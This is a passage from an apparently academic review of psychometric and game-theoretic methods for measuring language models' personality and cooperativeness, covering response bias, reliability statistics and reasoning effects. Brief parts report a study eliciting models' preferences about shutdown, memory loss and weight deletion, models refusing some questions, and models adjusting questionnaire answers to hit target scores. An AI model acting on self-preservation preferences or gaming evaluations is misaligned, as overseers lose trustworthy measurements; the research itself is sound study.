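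Respondents usually rate each statement from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). On a neuroticism scale, agreeing with a forward item, such as "I worry about things", indicates more of the trait, while agreeing with a reversed item, such as "I keep my cool", indicates less. Before averaging the answers, researchers subtract each answer to a reversed item from 6, so that a 2 becomes a 4.

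### Agreement with opposite statements

In 2023, *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 with about a million people who had rated the same 50 statements. The models often agreed both that they were extraverted and that they were introverted. The researchers measured this "agree bias" by subtracting the average recoded score on reversed items from the average score on forward items. A consistent respondent scores about 0, and one who strongly agrees with everything scores 5 − 1 = 4. GPT-4 scored 0.6, which was higher than 89% of people but not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both scored 1.5, which is very rare among people.

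The same researchers then had each model answer a 60-item questionnaire while playing 100 different personas. In human data, these items form five groups, one per trait, and forward and reversed items load in opposite directions. None of the models reproduced the five groups, and only GPT-4 showed some separation between forward and reversed items. The test therefore failed at the configural level.

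Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg (2024), in *Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables*, used no personas. They collected about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models and 365 from people, on a questionnaire covering six traits. For both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the first factor consisted almost entirely of reversed items, so the items had grouped by the direction of their wording and not by their meaning. (The third model gave the same answer to some items every time, which made a factor analysis impossible.)

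Someone who looked only at total scores would have missed this problem and might have concluded that the questionnaires worked for GPT-4. People who score high on honesty and humility tend to score low on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty, and GPT-4's scores showed the same pattern, though more weakly.

However, as in Contreras's study, repeated runs of one model are not separate respondents, and Peereboom and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis depends on treating a model as a population. Researchers need to test many models to find out whether models differ from one another the way people do.

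### A questionnaire for 244 models

In *Personality Without Persons?*, Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026) tested 244 models from 49 families. They first checked the content validity of five Big Five questionnaires, meaning whether the items were suitable for describing a language model. Items adapted for language models could pass this check, but the original human items did not. The researchers then gave the best questionnaire to all the models.

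Differences between models accounted for only 3% of the variation in scores. The questionnaire therefore barely distinguishes the models, though they may still behave differently. Four of the five traits also correlated with one another at 0.92 or more, so they carried almost the same information. A model's agreeableness score on such a test is little evidence of agreeableness in particular.

Training may explain part of this overlap. Zierahn and colleagues found that models scored higher on socially desirable traits after being trained to follow instructions. An agreeableness score, like Petrova and Burden's alignment scores, may therefore partly measure how much of this training a developer does.

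### Reordering and rewording the questions

A score is also of little use if it depends on the order of the questions. Tosato, Helbling and colleagues studied this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using a framework called PERSIST. They gave models a Big Five questionnaire and a shorter one on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy, 71 items in total. They put the items in 250 random orders and also wrote 100 paraphrases of each item. For these tests, they used a setting that removes nearly all random variation from a model's replies, so changes in the answers came mainly from the order or the wording.

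Larger models gave steadier answers, but even those with more than 400 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) had standard deviations above 0.3 on the five-point scale. Some of this improvement may not reflect real stability, because larger models gave more extreme answers, which have less room to vary. Paraphrasing made answers significantly more variable than reordering alone did, but only among models with at least 50 billion parameters, of which there were just four.

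The standard deviation of 0.3 is for answers to single questions, but a trait score averages several. The Big Five questionnaire has nine items for agreeableness, so if a new order shifts each answer independently, the standard deviation of their average is 0.3/√9 = 0.1. It stays at 0.3 if the new order shifts all nine answers together. Tosato and colleagues suggest that current models may lack the architectural foundations for consistent behaviour, but variation in answers to single questions is not enough to establish this.

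Researchers can avoid the order effects by asking each question in a new conversation. In PERSIST, the order mattered only when the model could see the earlier questions and its answers. Having models reason before answering usually made their answers more variable. Tosato and colleagues think this happened because the models produced different justifications on different runs, which led to different answers.

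Averaging over many orders and wordings reduces this kind of instability. It does not remove a tendency to choose high numbers whatever the question.

### Separating the trait from response bias

Response bias is a tendency to pick one end of a scale or one labelled option whatever the item says. In June 2026, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff measured it in 56 models in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*. They describe each answer as

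x = m + k(θ − m) + b + ε

Here m is the midpoint of the scale, θ is the respondent's trait, b is the response bias and ε is random error. The keying k is +1 for forward items and −1 for reversed ones. A positive b raises every answer, while a high θ raises answers to forward items and lowers answers to reversed ones.

Suppose the scale runs from 1 to 5, so m = 3, and ignore ε. One model is fairly agreeable and has no bias. The other is average in agreeableness but adds a point to every answer.

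| | θ | b | Answer to forward items | Answer to reversed items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Agreeable model** | 4 | 0 | 3 + 1 + 0 = 4 | 3 − 1 + 0 = 2 |
| **Biased model** | 3 | 1 | 3 + 0 + 1 = 4 | 3 − 0 + 1 = 4 |

Both models would score 4 on a questionnaire with only forward items, however many items it had. With both types of item, researchers can recover θ and b from the average forward answer F and the average reversed answer R, before recoding:

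θ = m + (F − R)/2 and b = (F + R)/2 − m

For the biased model, this gives θ = 3 + (4 − 4)/2 = 3 and b = (4 + 4)/2 − 3 = 1. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff use the term response orthogonality for the share of items on which trait and bias push the answer in opposite directions. A test with equal numbers of forward and reversed items is fully orthogonal.

The formula also predicts how F and R should correlate across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in θ, the correlation will be negative, because those with high F will have low R. If they differ mainly in b, the correlation will be positive, because both averages will rise and fall together. On the agreeableness items of the IPIP-NEO-300, the correlation was −0.69 among 20,993 people and +0.61 among the 56 models.

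If trait and bias are independent and random error is small, bias accounts for (1 + r)/2 of the variation between respondents, where r is this correlation. For agreeableness, that is 16% in people and 81% in models, and the confidence interval for the models' correlation corresponds to a bias share of 71% to 88%. Across all five traits, the share was 9–16% in people and 81–90% in models, so agreeableness was the trait least affected by bias in the models.

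These percentages describe differences among 56 particular models, most of them open models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Five of the models gave the same answer to every item, but without them the bias share for agreeableness is still about 78%. The correlation was weaker among the ten proprietary models than among the others, but still positive.

Some models were also biased towards high numbers and others towards low ones. A general habit of agreeing with the user doesn't explain this, because it would have pushed them all the same way. A tendency to give socially desirable answers doesn't explain it either, because a model that answers as an agreeable person would agree with the forward items and disagree with the reversed ones, which raises θ and not b.

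### Why a high Cronbach's alpha is not enough

Researchers often defend a questionnaire by reporting Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how well its items agree with one another. For n items with an average correlation of r̄, the standardised version is

α = n r̄ / (1 + (n − 1) r̄)

Researchers commonly accept a Cronbach's alpha of 0.7 or more. A high alpha shows that the items correlate, but response bias can cause that correlation just as a trait can.

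Suppose a group of models are equally agreeable and differ only in bias, which makes any two forward items correlate at 0.61. With ten forward items, alpha is 6.1/6.49 = 0.94. That alpha looks excellent, but the test contains no information about differences in agreeableness.

Now suppose that five of the ten items are reversed. After recoding, a bias towards high numbers raises the scores on the forward items and lowers the scores on the reversed ones. Of the 45 pairs of items, 20 correlate at +0.61 and 25 at −0.61, so the average correlation is about −0.07 and alpha falls to −1.7. The negative value shows that the items have no trait in common.

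Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found much the same pattern in real data from 29 scales and tasks covering personality and attitudes to risk. When all or nearly all the items were scored in the same direction, the models' alphas were between 0.85 and 0.96. On balanced tests, the items barely correlated, and alpha fell as low as −0.52. The share of reversed items correlated at −0.95 with the average correlation between items. In people, this correlation was much weaker, at −0.41, and answers remained consistent on balanced tests.

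A failure to understand negation does not fully explain this pattern. One of the questionnaires had an explicit negation in only one of its 30 items, and leaving out negated items from the IPIP-NEO-300 hardly changed the results. The pattern also held in ten versions of the procedure, including some that reversed the order of the answer options.

Even with reversed items, a high alpha does not prove that a scale measures one trait. In the 2023 persona experiment, Llama 2's alpha averaged 0.94 across the five traits, but a statistical model with one factor per trait fitted its answers badly, with a CFI of 0.49. The human answers fitted better, at 0.79, but also fell short of the 0.95 that the researchers regarded as acceptable.

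### Labels and positions in games

Switching from questionnaires to games does not remove response bias. In Meyer, Garcia and Wulff's study, models also chose between gambles. Once the tasks were balanced, these choices were no more consistent than the models' answers to questionnaires. In a game, the equivalent of a reversed item is a version that swaps the labels of the cooperative option and the alternative.

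Herr, Acero and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Strategic Decision Makers?*, tested four models on a prisoner's dilemma with options A and B. They varied which label meant cooperation and which option came first. They also varied whether the prompt told each player to put their own gain or the common gain first. The published choices give these cooperation rates, averaged over the other variations:

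| | A means cooperate | B means cooperate | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 25% | 59% | 42% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13% | 73% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% | 72% |
| Llama 3 8B | 75% | 25% | 50% |

GPT-4 Turbo was the least cooperative model when A meant cooperation and the most cooperative when B meant cooperation. Llama chose A three quarters of the time, whether or not it meant cooperation. A benchmark with fixed labels could therefore have ranked either model above the other, depending on which label meant cooperation.

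These models had to answer immediately. When they reasoned first, swapping the labels changed each model's cooperation rate by less than 8 points. But GPT-4o still chose whichever option came second about 71% of the time. Designers therefore have to balance position as well as labels. Two labels and two positions make four versions of each dilemma, and every model should play all four equally often.

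The problem persists in newer open models. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) found that models including Qwen3 and gpt-oss consistently preferred actions labeled with particular letters, which partly explained why they missed the choices that would have earned them the most.

Balancing stops a preference for one label from raising or lowering the average cooperation rate, but the average may still not measure cooperation. A model that responds only to labels will cooperate in half of the trials in a balanced test. Llama's average of 50% therefore looks like moderate cooperativeness, though the payoffs may not have affected its choices. Designers should report the rate for each label and position as well as the average.

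The same reasoning supports part of Affonso's results. The benchmark randomises the labels and order of the options, so a preference for a particular label or position would pull a model's cooperation rate towards 50%. Such a preference cannot explain why GPT-5 Nano cooperated in 1.5% of rounds or Claude Opus 4.6 in 71.5%. A rate near 50%, such as GPT-4o Mini's 50.3%, is harder to interpret without separate rates for each label and order.

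Scenarios that ask for a yes or no need similar care. In *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, Braun (2025) gave five models thousands of questions about legal texts in several forms, including "Do you agree that this clause is valid?" and "Do you disagree that this clause is valid?" Braun concludes that in English the models lean towards "no", whether it means agreement or disagreement. No clear pattern emerged in German or Polish.

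Treating the two forms as a forward and a reversed item suggests a different reading of the published counts. An unbiased model that answers yes to 40% of the "agree" questions should answer yes to 60% of the "disagree" questions, so the two rates should add up to 100%. For four of the five models, they add up to between 120% and 130%, a lean of 10 to 15 points towards "yes" on each form. GPT-4o's rates add up to 98%, so it had almost no bias.

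Braun reached the opposite conclusion by comparing the number of "no" answers in each form with how often the model chose the second option in a neutral question. But in the "disagree" form, "no" means the first option. Confusion over the word "disagree" may explain some of the apparent lean towards "yes". A cooperation benchmark can check for both problems by asking "Would you share the data?" in half its trials and "Would you keep the data to yourself?" in the other half.

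### Whether better models or better items solve the problem

Response bias is weaker in the most capable models. On agreeableness, the proprietary models in Meyer, Garcia and Wulff's study were significantly less biased than the open ones, and their typical bias matched that of the median person. This comparison makes the models look too good, because random error inflates the bias estimates for individual people. Across all the scales and tasks with both kinds of item, the proprietary models' bias was about half that of the open models but more than twice that of the average human profile. Among the open models, size made little difference to bias.

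Familiarity with the tests may partly explain the improvement. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) examined 21 models and found strong signs that they had memorised popular questionnaires, including the Big Five questionnaire in PERSIST. The models could also adjust their answers to reach a target score. A model that knows which items are reversed can answer them consistently without any stable trait. Consistent with this, Meyer, Garcia and Wulff found more bias on the risk tests, which probably appear less often in training data, than on the personality tests. These findings do not show how much of the improvement comes from memory, but they are a good reason to test cooperation with new scenarios.

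Adapting the items to language models has had limited benefit. Tosato and colleagues reasonably replaced "Is depressed, blue", which presupposes human feelings, with "Focuses on negative aspects", but their adapted items were just as unstable as the originals. Zierahn and colleagues' adapted items described models better, but the traits were still not distinct from one another. Both studies adapted human traits, so they leave open whether a questionnaire built around differences that models actually show would work better.

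The failure of human questionnaires is weak evidence that models have no dispositions. An earlier paper, *LLMs Aren't Human* (Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues, 2026), argues that models' answers to personality tests do not fully meet any of six defining characteristics of personality. But a model could have a stable tendency to cooperate without having a personality in this sense. Meyer, Garcia and Wulff also warn against concluding too early that models lack dispositions, because items such as "I like to go to parties" may be the wrong way to look for them.

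In *Machine individuality*, Kriegmair and Wulff (2026) looked for stable differences between models without using a personality questionnaire. They had ten open models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how moral or exciting each word was, and repeated every rating five times. Because every model rated the same words, they could separate a model's general preference for high or low numbers from its distinctive judgements about particular words.

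These distinctive judgements accounted for 16.9% of the variation on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word was to 34.0% for whether it seemed masculine or feminine. They were also related across scales, since a model's distinctive ratings on 13 scales predicted its distinctive ratings on the remaining one better than other models' ratings did.

This is good evidence that models differ in stable ways that response bias cannot explain. It does not yet show that they are disposed to act differently, because a model may rate the word "betrayal" unusually harshly and still defect. Kriegmair and Wulff leave open whether the differences predict behaviour, and *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (Jung et al., 2026) found that scores on human tests did not match what models did in practical tasks. Kriegmair and Wulff's method could, however, be applied directly to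 choices. If many models played the same large set of balanced dilemmas several times, researchers could separate a general tendency to cooperate from a preference for certain labels and from each model's reactions to particular situations.

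## Separating the model from the context

Before researchers can separate a model's general tendency to cooperate from its reactions to particular situations, they have to decide what counts as "the model". A developer releases weights, the numbers adjusted during training. In a test, those weights run with a system prompt (standing instructions that come before the conversation), sometimes with a persona or a reasoning setting, and often inside a harness, the software that gives an AI agent its tools and memory. Changing any of these can change the cooperation rate.

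### What counts as the respondent

*Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) distinguishes treating a model with its default settings as one respondent from giving one model many roles and treating it as a population. A cooperation rate measured when the model is instructed to be selfish belongs to the second approach, and it is weak evidence of what the model does without that instruction.

Models that share base weights can still behave differently. In *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, Hung (2026) asked eight models about 15 outcomes, such as being shut down or losing their memory between conversations. Two of the models, Llama 3.1 70B and Hermes 3.1, have the same base weights and differ only in later training. Their preferences correlated at 0.05, while Llama's correlated at about 0.6 with those of DeepSeek and GLM, which share none of its weights. However, Hermes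 gave a usable answer to only 37% of the questions, so its results may be mostly noise.

A practical rule is to include in the respondent whatever will stay fixed when people use the score. A hospital that will always run a model with one system prompt and one reasoning setting should test that combination. Readers of a public leaderboard will use many prompts, so for them the prompt is part of the context, and the leaderboard should average over a range of prompts.

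### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

The reasoning setting controls whether a model writes out its working before it answers, and for how long. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared models with and without reasoning in a one-shot, four-player public goods game. Each model played 100 times, and each time it either contributed all its points or kept them all.

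| Developer and models | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: GPT-4o, o1 | 96% | 20% |
| Google: Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 100% | 2% |
| DeepSeek: V3, R1 | 23% | 0% |
| Anthropic: Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking | 99% | 93% |

Cooperation fell with reasoning in all four pairs, but by very different amounts. Differences between developers account for 47% of the variation in these eight rates, the common effect of reasoning for 34%, and the interaction between the two for 19%. Google's model was the most cooperative without reasoning and almost the least cooperative with it. Three of the pairs compare separately released models, which may differ in ways other than reasoning. The Claude pair compares the same model with reasoning switched off and on, and its rate fell by just 6 points.

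Li and Shirado also made GPT-4o reason in steps, and its cooperation rate fell from 96% to 33% with 15 steps. GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one published example the last step included "ensure self-interest". Some of the fall may therefore come from a selfish goal that the steps added to the prompt.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in a longer game. Groups of seven agents played 15 rounds, and each agent could contribute up to 20 tokens per round. Agents could also join an institution whose members reward and punish one another. The four models without reasoning contributed 13.7 to 18.7 tokens on average, while the reasoning models contributed 5.4 to 12.6.

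But within a single model, OpenAI's o3-mini, contributions rose with more reasoning, from 9.3 tokens at the low reasoning setting to 11.1 at medium and 12.6 at high. Over the same settings, its average payoff fell from 43.7 to 37.0 tokens per round, below the 40 that players get if no one contributes. Punishment probably explains much of this loss, because it costs the punisher one token and the target three, and o3-mini punished more relative to how often it rewarded at higher settings. More reasoning therefore made o3-mini more cooperative when measured by contributions but less so when measured by the joint outcome.

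A larger study, *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (Kumar, Bharathwaj and Jurgens, 2026), found no average effect of reasoning. It tested 41 open models on six games and scored play from 0 (the best joint outcome) to 1 (the selfish equilibrium). Reasoning versions scored 0.021 higher than others, with a 95% interval from −0.067 to 0.110. Asking models to reason step by step changed the score by only 0.003.

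This result does not contradict the 2025 findings. The six games include a weakest-link game, where high effort is not a sacrifice, and the analysis assumes that reasoning has the same effect in every game. Reasoning could lower contributions to a public good but improve coordination, and averaging across the games would hide both effects. Reasoning also seems to change newer models' behavior less. Tewolde and colleagues ran two of CoopEval's models without reasoning, and these also defected in the one-shot games. In Affonso's games, most of which lasted ten rounds, Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated at almost the same rate with and without thinking (39.3% and 39.8%), as did Gemini 2.5 Flash (26.5% and 28.5%).

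### Generalizability theory

The effect of reasoning depends on the model, the game and the definition of cooperation. Generalizability theory, which psychologists developed in the 1960s and 1970s, measures how much such dependence affects a score. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (Kishore, 2026) explains the theory's two steps for language models. A G-study estimates how much each source contributes to the variation in scores. A D-study then uses these estimates to predict how reliable other test designs would be.

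Suppose several models play in several contexts, with repeated trials in each. One trial's score is

score = overall average + model + context + model-by-context interaction + residual

The model term is how far a model's average over all contexts lies above or below the other models' averages. The context term is the shift common to the models in the framing experiments, and the interaction is the model-specific changes seen in those experiments. The residual covers chance differences between trials. Each term has a variance, written σ².

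If every model plays in the same contexts, the shared shifts cannot change the ranking. The generalizability coefficient is then

G = σ²(model) / [σ²(model) + σ²(interaction)/c + σ²(residual)/(c × t)]

where c is the number of contexts and t the number of trials in each. G is roughly the correlation one would expect between the models' scores on this test and on another test of the same size with different contexts.

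In an invented example, the variances are 0.02 for the model, 0.03 for the interaction and 0.15 for the residual. Two hundred trials in one context give

G = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03 + 0.15/200) = 0.39

The same 200 trials spread over ten contexts give

G = 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.03/10 + 0.15/200) = 0.84

| Contexts | Trials in each | G |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 100 | 0.56 |
| 10 | 20 | 0.84 |
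| 40 | 5 | 0.93 |

Extra trials in a single context cannot raise G above 0.40, because they reduce only the residual. They do make the test look reliable, though. If the researchers repeated all 200 trials in the same context, the two sets of scores would correlate at about 0.99, because the interaction between model and context would be the same both times.

Comparing models that played in different contexts is harder because the shared shifts no longer cancel. The coefficient for this comparison, Φ (phi), adds σ²(context)/c to the denominator. If the context variance is 0.05, Φ is 0.20 for one context and 0.70 for ten.

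The choice of coefficient also depends on what a user wants to know. A hospital that will use a model in only one context does not need to generalise to others. The interaction between the model and that context is part of what the hospital wants to measure, so 200 trials there are close to ideal.

Han and colleagues' experiment with payoff sizes allows a rough estimate of G for real cooperation rates. Converting their published shares of variation into variance components, assuming they come from a standard analysis of variance, gives a G of about 0.44 for a test in one language at one payoff size and about 0.87 for all five languages and ten payoff sizes together. Both estimates are very uncertain because the experiment included only five models, and neither covers other games or stories.

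Hung ran a full G-study on preferences rather than cooperation. The study used five "instruments", meaning prompt formats for finding out what a model prefers, and asked every question five times. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers, so the analysis covers the other five. G for a model's ranking of the outcomes was 0.35. Doubling the repetitions would raise it to only 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

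These projections assume that new contexts differ from one another as much as the old ones do. Two of Hung's instruments, a forced choice and a prediction of that same choice, gave average rankings that correlated at 0.99, so they were practically one instrument. The forced choice correlated at −0.29 with a third instrument. Ten retellings of the prisoner's dilemma could amount to one or two contexts. Their G would be high for other retellings but a poor guide to common-pool games.

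### Scenarios and personas in a situational-judgement test

A situational-judgement test describes a realistic problem and asks the respondent to choose among several reasonable actions. *Measure what Matters* (Yost, Jain and colleagues, 2025) presents one about police work. Each scenario has six actions, one for each of six personality traits, including agreeableness. The researchers mainly tested Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and had it play police officers with different backgrounds and working styles.

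The scenario accounted for 38.9% of the variation in responses, and average differences between personas accounted for only 3.8%. Both figures come from one model playing many officers, so they don't measure how much models differ from one another or show that circumstances matter ten times as much as a model's character.

Yost and colleagues argue that the remaining 57.3% of the variation is not just noise, but they did not estimate how much of it comes from personas reacting differently to the same scenario. Such interactions can be large in people. *A Multi-Faceted Approach to Scrutinizing the Reliability of a Measure* (2017) reports that, in a scenario-based test for teachers, the interaction between person and scenario made up almost 60% of the variation on one scale and 32% on another.

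Even a 3.8% share of the variance can produce reliable differences between personas if the test has enough scenarios. If the whole remainder varied independently from one scenario to the next, G for the personas would be 0.06 with one scenario and 0.87 with 100. The scenario's own 38.9% would not affect the ranking of personas who all faced the same scenarios.

### The person–situation debate

Psychologists argued over the same kind of evidence for decades. In 1968, Walter Mischel pointed out that people's behaviour in one situation correlates only weakly with their behaviour in another, rarely above 0.3, and questioned whether broad traits explain much. Defenders of traits replied that single acts are poor measures and that researchers should average over many. Both sides had a point, because if behaviour in any two situations correlates at 0.3, the average over 20 situations has a reliability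 of 0.90 but still predicts any single act poorly.

Later theories accept that behaviour varies a lot and look for stability in how it varies. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026) describes Whole Trait Theory, in which a trait is a distribution of momentary states around a stable level. An extravert is often quiet but is talkative more often than an introvert is. The paper also cites a study of Reddit users in which 72% to 74% of the variation in 26 traits was within individuals, although this figure includes measurement error. Large effects of context on a language model's cooperation rate are therefore not evidence that it lacks traits, unless similar variation in people is evidence that they lack traits too.

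Mischel and Yuichi Shoda proposed a different kind of stability, in which a person has characteristic if–then patterns. Two people could be equally generous on average, yet one may be generous to friends and guarded with strangers while the other is polite to strangers and takes friends for granted. *Towards Human-Like Interaction* (2026) adds that people with different traits may make the same choice when social norms or the task leave little room for any other. CoopEval's instruction to maximise points may have this effect.

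An if–then pattern is part of the model-by-context interaction in a G-study. That interaction counts as error in the formula for G, but Mischel and Shoda treat it as personality. A low G therefore means that a model's average in a few contexts poorly predicts its average in others. A model could still behave consistently, with perfectly repeatable reactions to each context.

*Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* tested nine models in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, with and without telling them how similar their partner was to them on a scale from 0% to 100%. Without this information, all except GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so an ordinary benchmark could not have distinguished the other eight. When told the similarity, six models went from always defecting at 0% to always cooperating at 100%. GPT-5.4 Mini defected at every level. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 7 of 10 trials at 80%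 similarity, but never above that level.

These patterns might reflect self-interest rather than generosity. Suppose a player reads the score s as the probability that its partner will make the same choice. With CoopEval's payoffs, cooperation then earns 2s points on average and defection earns s + 3(1 − s) = 3 − 2s, so a purely selfish player would cooperate when s is above 75%. The models' written reasoning fits this explanation, since it usually mentioned their own payoff and rarely the joint one. GPT-5.4 Mini, by contrast, tended to treat the partner's choice as independent of its own. The models may therefore differ in how they reason about similar partners rather than in how much weight they give the partner's payoff.

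Some apparent patterns are too erratic to count as if–then patterns. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how much of a game's history models could see. In one dilemma, without reasoning, Llama 4 Scout cooperated in 0.7% of rounds with a history length of 2, 99.3% with 3, and 0% with 5. With a length of 80, the average was 66.6% and the standard deviation across three runs was 46.9 points. Two runs that settled on constant cooperation and one that settled on constant defection would produce about these figures. Rounds from the same run are therefore not independent trials, so the t in the formula for G should count runs.

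### What an average hides about a reciprocator

Affonso's strict reciprocators mostly copy their partner's last move, a trait that a cooperation rate could hide. Suppose a reciprocator cooperates 95% of the time after its partner cooperates and 5% after its partner defects, while a second model ignores its partner and cooperates 50% of the time. Both models play one partner who cooperates in 90% of rounds and another who cooperates in 10%.

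| | Friendly partner | Hostile partner | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reciprocator** | 86% | 14% | 50% |
| **Indifferent model** | 50% | 50% | 50% |

The two models have the same average cooperation rate, so the model term accounts for none of the variation. Half of the variation is a shift between contexts that both models share, and the other half is interaction between model and context. A researcher who ran a G-study on cooperation rates would conclude that the test cannot distinguish the two models, even though anyone who played against them would quickly notice the difference.

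To check whether the reciprocator has a trait, researchers should score its responsiveness, which is the cooperation rate after cooperation minus the rate after defection. This is 90 points for the reciprocator and 0 for the indifferent model. They can then calculate G for this score over different games, wordings and languages. If G is high, reciprocity is a stable property of models even where the average cooperation rate is not. If responsiveness is 90 points in a prisoner's dilemma with lettered options and 10 points in a public goods game, copying the last move is specific to one kind of test.

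Affonso's published rates cannot separate the model's effect from the context's, because they pool all the cooperation games and come from play with partners who often reacted to the model's moves.

A model that consistently reciprocates may still be selfish, because rewarding cooperation and punishing defection can be the highest-scoring strategy in a repeated game. Cooperation in an announced last round would be evidence against selfishness, unless the model is only copying its partner, as Claude Opus 4.6 may have done.

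### A design that could tell the three answers apart

Researchers could use a crossed design, in which every model plays every combination of conditions, to find out whether a benchmark score reflects a general trait, a stable response pattern or a test-specific habit. The design should vary both circumstances and versions. *Circumstances* give a player a reason to act differently, such as a hostile partner or an announced last round. *Versions* are the games and wordings in which those circumstances occur.

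One such experiment could use six repeated social dilemmas, each in five wordings that convey the same information. Every wording would appear with a friendly or hostile partner and with or without an announced last round, giving 6 × 5 × 2 × 2 = 120 combinations. With four arrangements of labels and positions and five runs of each, every model would play 2,400 games. The partners would play sequences of moves drawn in advance, the same for every model. The games would have to be short, because over many rounds a model could detect that its partner's moves do not depend on its own.

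The three explanations predict different results:

| | Differences between models' averages | Models react differently to circumstances, in the same way in every version | Models' differences change with the version |
|---|---|---|---|
| **General trait** | Large | Small | Small |
| **Stable response pattern** | Large or small | Large | Small |
| **Test-specific habit** | Small | Small | Large |

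Hung's analysis can be used to separate the last two rows. Of the variation between models in how they ranked the outcomes, 12.4% stayed the same across instruments and 87.6% changed with the instrument. The same split can be calculated for cooperation by replacing outcomes with circumstances and instruments with versions. Hung also simulated models whose preferences did not depend on the instrument. Because of noise, the calculation still attributed an average of 28% of the variation to the instrument, so researchers need such a simulation to interpret the percentage.

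The results would probably be mixed. Reciprocity might hold across versions while behaviour in the last round changes, and only some models might be stable. Hung's results were also uneven. When G was calculated separately for each outcome, it was 0.89 for human oversight but zero for four others, including the deletion of a model's weights.

There is some evidence that language models have behavioural traits of other kinds. In *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents*, Zhao, Gao and colleagues (2026) analysed 27,803 records of AI agents at work, covering 80 models, 12 kinds of task and 50 harnesses. After removing the average effects of task and harness, they kept only the features of an agent's actions and language that were stable within a task, correlated at 0.3 or more between tasks, and differed between models. Of 318 features, 79 met all three criteria, and these grouped into six factors,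 such as how much an agent plans and how much it talks.

None of the six is cooperativeness, and the researchers excluded records of several agents working together. The threshold of 0.3 is also about the level that Mischel considered disappointing in people. Still, a quarter of the features passed, so some of a model's behaviour does not depend on the test. Researchers could apply the same three checks to cooperation rates and responsiveness.

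A large model term in a crossed design would not prove that the stable property is cooperativeness. Kishore simulated language models grading short texts and gave them a preference for longer ones. The scores had a G of 0.93 and agreed well with human raters, but were still biased toward longer texts. Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, found a related problem in real data when 16 models rated school lessons. The models agreed with one another more than with expert raters, and the choice of model and prompt accounted for only 15% of the error in their ratings when these were compared with how much pupils learned. In a cooperation benchmark, the stable property could similarly be skill at reading payoffs.

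The number of models also limits what a crossed design can show. With 25 independent models, the 95% confidence interval for the variance between them would run from about 0.6 to 1.9 times the estimate, even if the researchers measured each model perfectly.

Missing answers can shrink the sample further. In Hung's study, Claude refused to answer 18.4% of the questions, and models refused most often when asked how much of one outcome they would trade for another. If a cooperation study dropped every model that sometimes refuses to play, its results would describe only the remaining models, so researchers should report refusals for each model and version.

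## Whether test scores predict cooperation outside the test

Cooperation scores could mean the same thing in every game and still be useless for predicting how a model works with others outside the games. Invariance concerns how θ relates to the score, not whether θ relates to behaviour elsewhere. For example, six games that all measured skill at reading payoffs could rank models the same way without helping to predict which models share computing time at work.

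Researchers therefore need a separate measure of behaviour outside the test, which psychologists call a criterion, and a correlation between it and the test score across models. Noise in either measure lowers the correlation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of test × reliability of criterion)

If the test has a reliability of 0.9, the measure of cooperation outside the test has a reliability of 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.6, researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.40. A modest correlation can therefore reflect a stronger link, but a correlation near zero between two reliable measures is evidence against one.

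A score could predict cooperation outside the test without measuring cooperativeness, because capable models may do better both in games and at work. Researchers therefore also have to check whether the score predicts anything that general ability does not.

### Six games and a scientific report

Kumar and colleagues tested 41 open models on six games and also had them work in teams. They found no earlier study that had checked whether behaviour in games predicts performance in realistic joint work.

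In each game, ten players form two groups of five. In three of the games, a player has to give something up to cooperate, at least in a single round. The first is a common-pool game. Each player may take up to 10 tokens from a stock of 100, and the experimenter triples what remains and divides it among all ten. A token left in the stock is worth 3 to the players together but only 0.3 to the player who left it. The second is a version of this game in which players can pay to punish members of their own group who take too much. The third is a public goods game.

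In the other three games, a player earns more by cooperating if everyone else cooperates. One is a weakest-link game. In another, the collective-risk game, the players must together contribute 100 tokens over ten rounds or face a 50% chance of losing all their savings. If the other nine give one token per round, the tenth player keeps 90 tokens by doing the same, but only 50 on average by giving nothing.

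The last is the O-Ring game, named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. Each player spends points on units of effort drawn from a shared pool, and one player's low effort can ruin the team's output. If all ten draw 6 units, both teams just pass the threshold and each player earns 20 − 6 = 14 points. If one player drops to 5, the project fails and that player loses 5 points. A player who draws more than 6 wastes their own points.

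Kumar and colleagues' criterion task used a chain of four teams, each with two or three agents. The teams prepared a dataset, modelled it, evaluated the results and wrote a report on one shared budget. The datasets were synthetic, so the correct findings were known. A language model, GPT-5.4 Mini, judged each report's accuracy, quality and completeness. The analysis covers 3,473 combinations of model and conditions, such as task and budget size.

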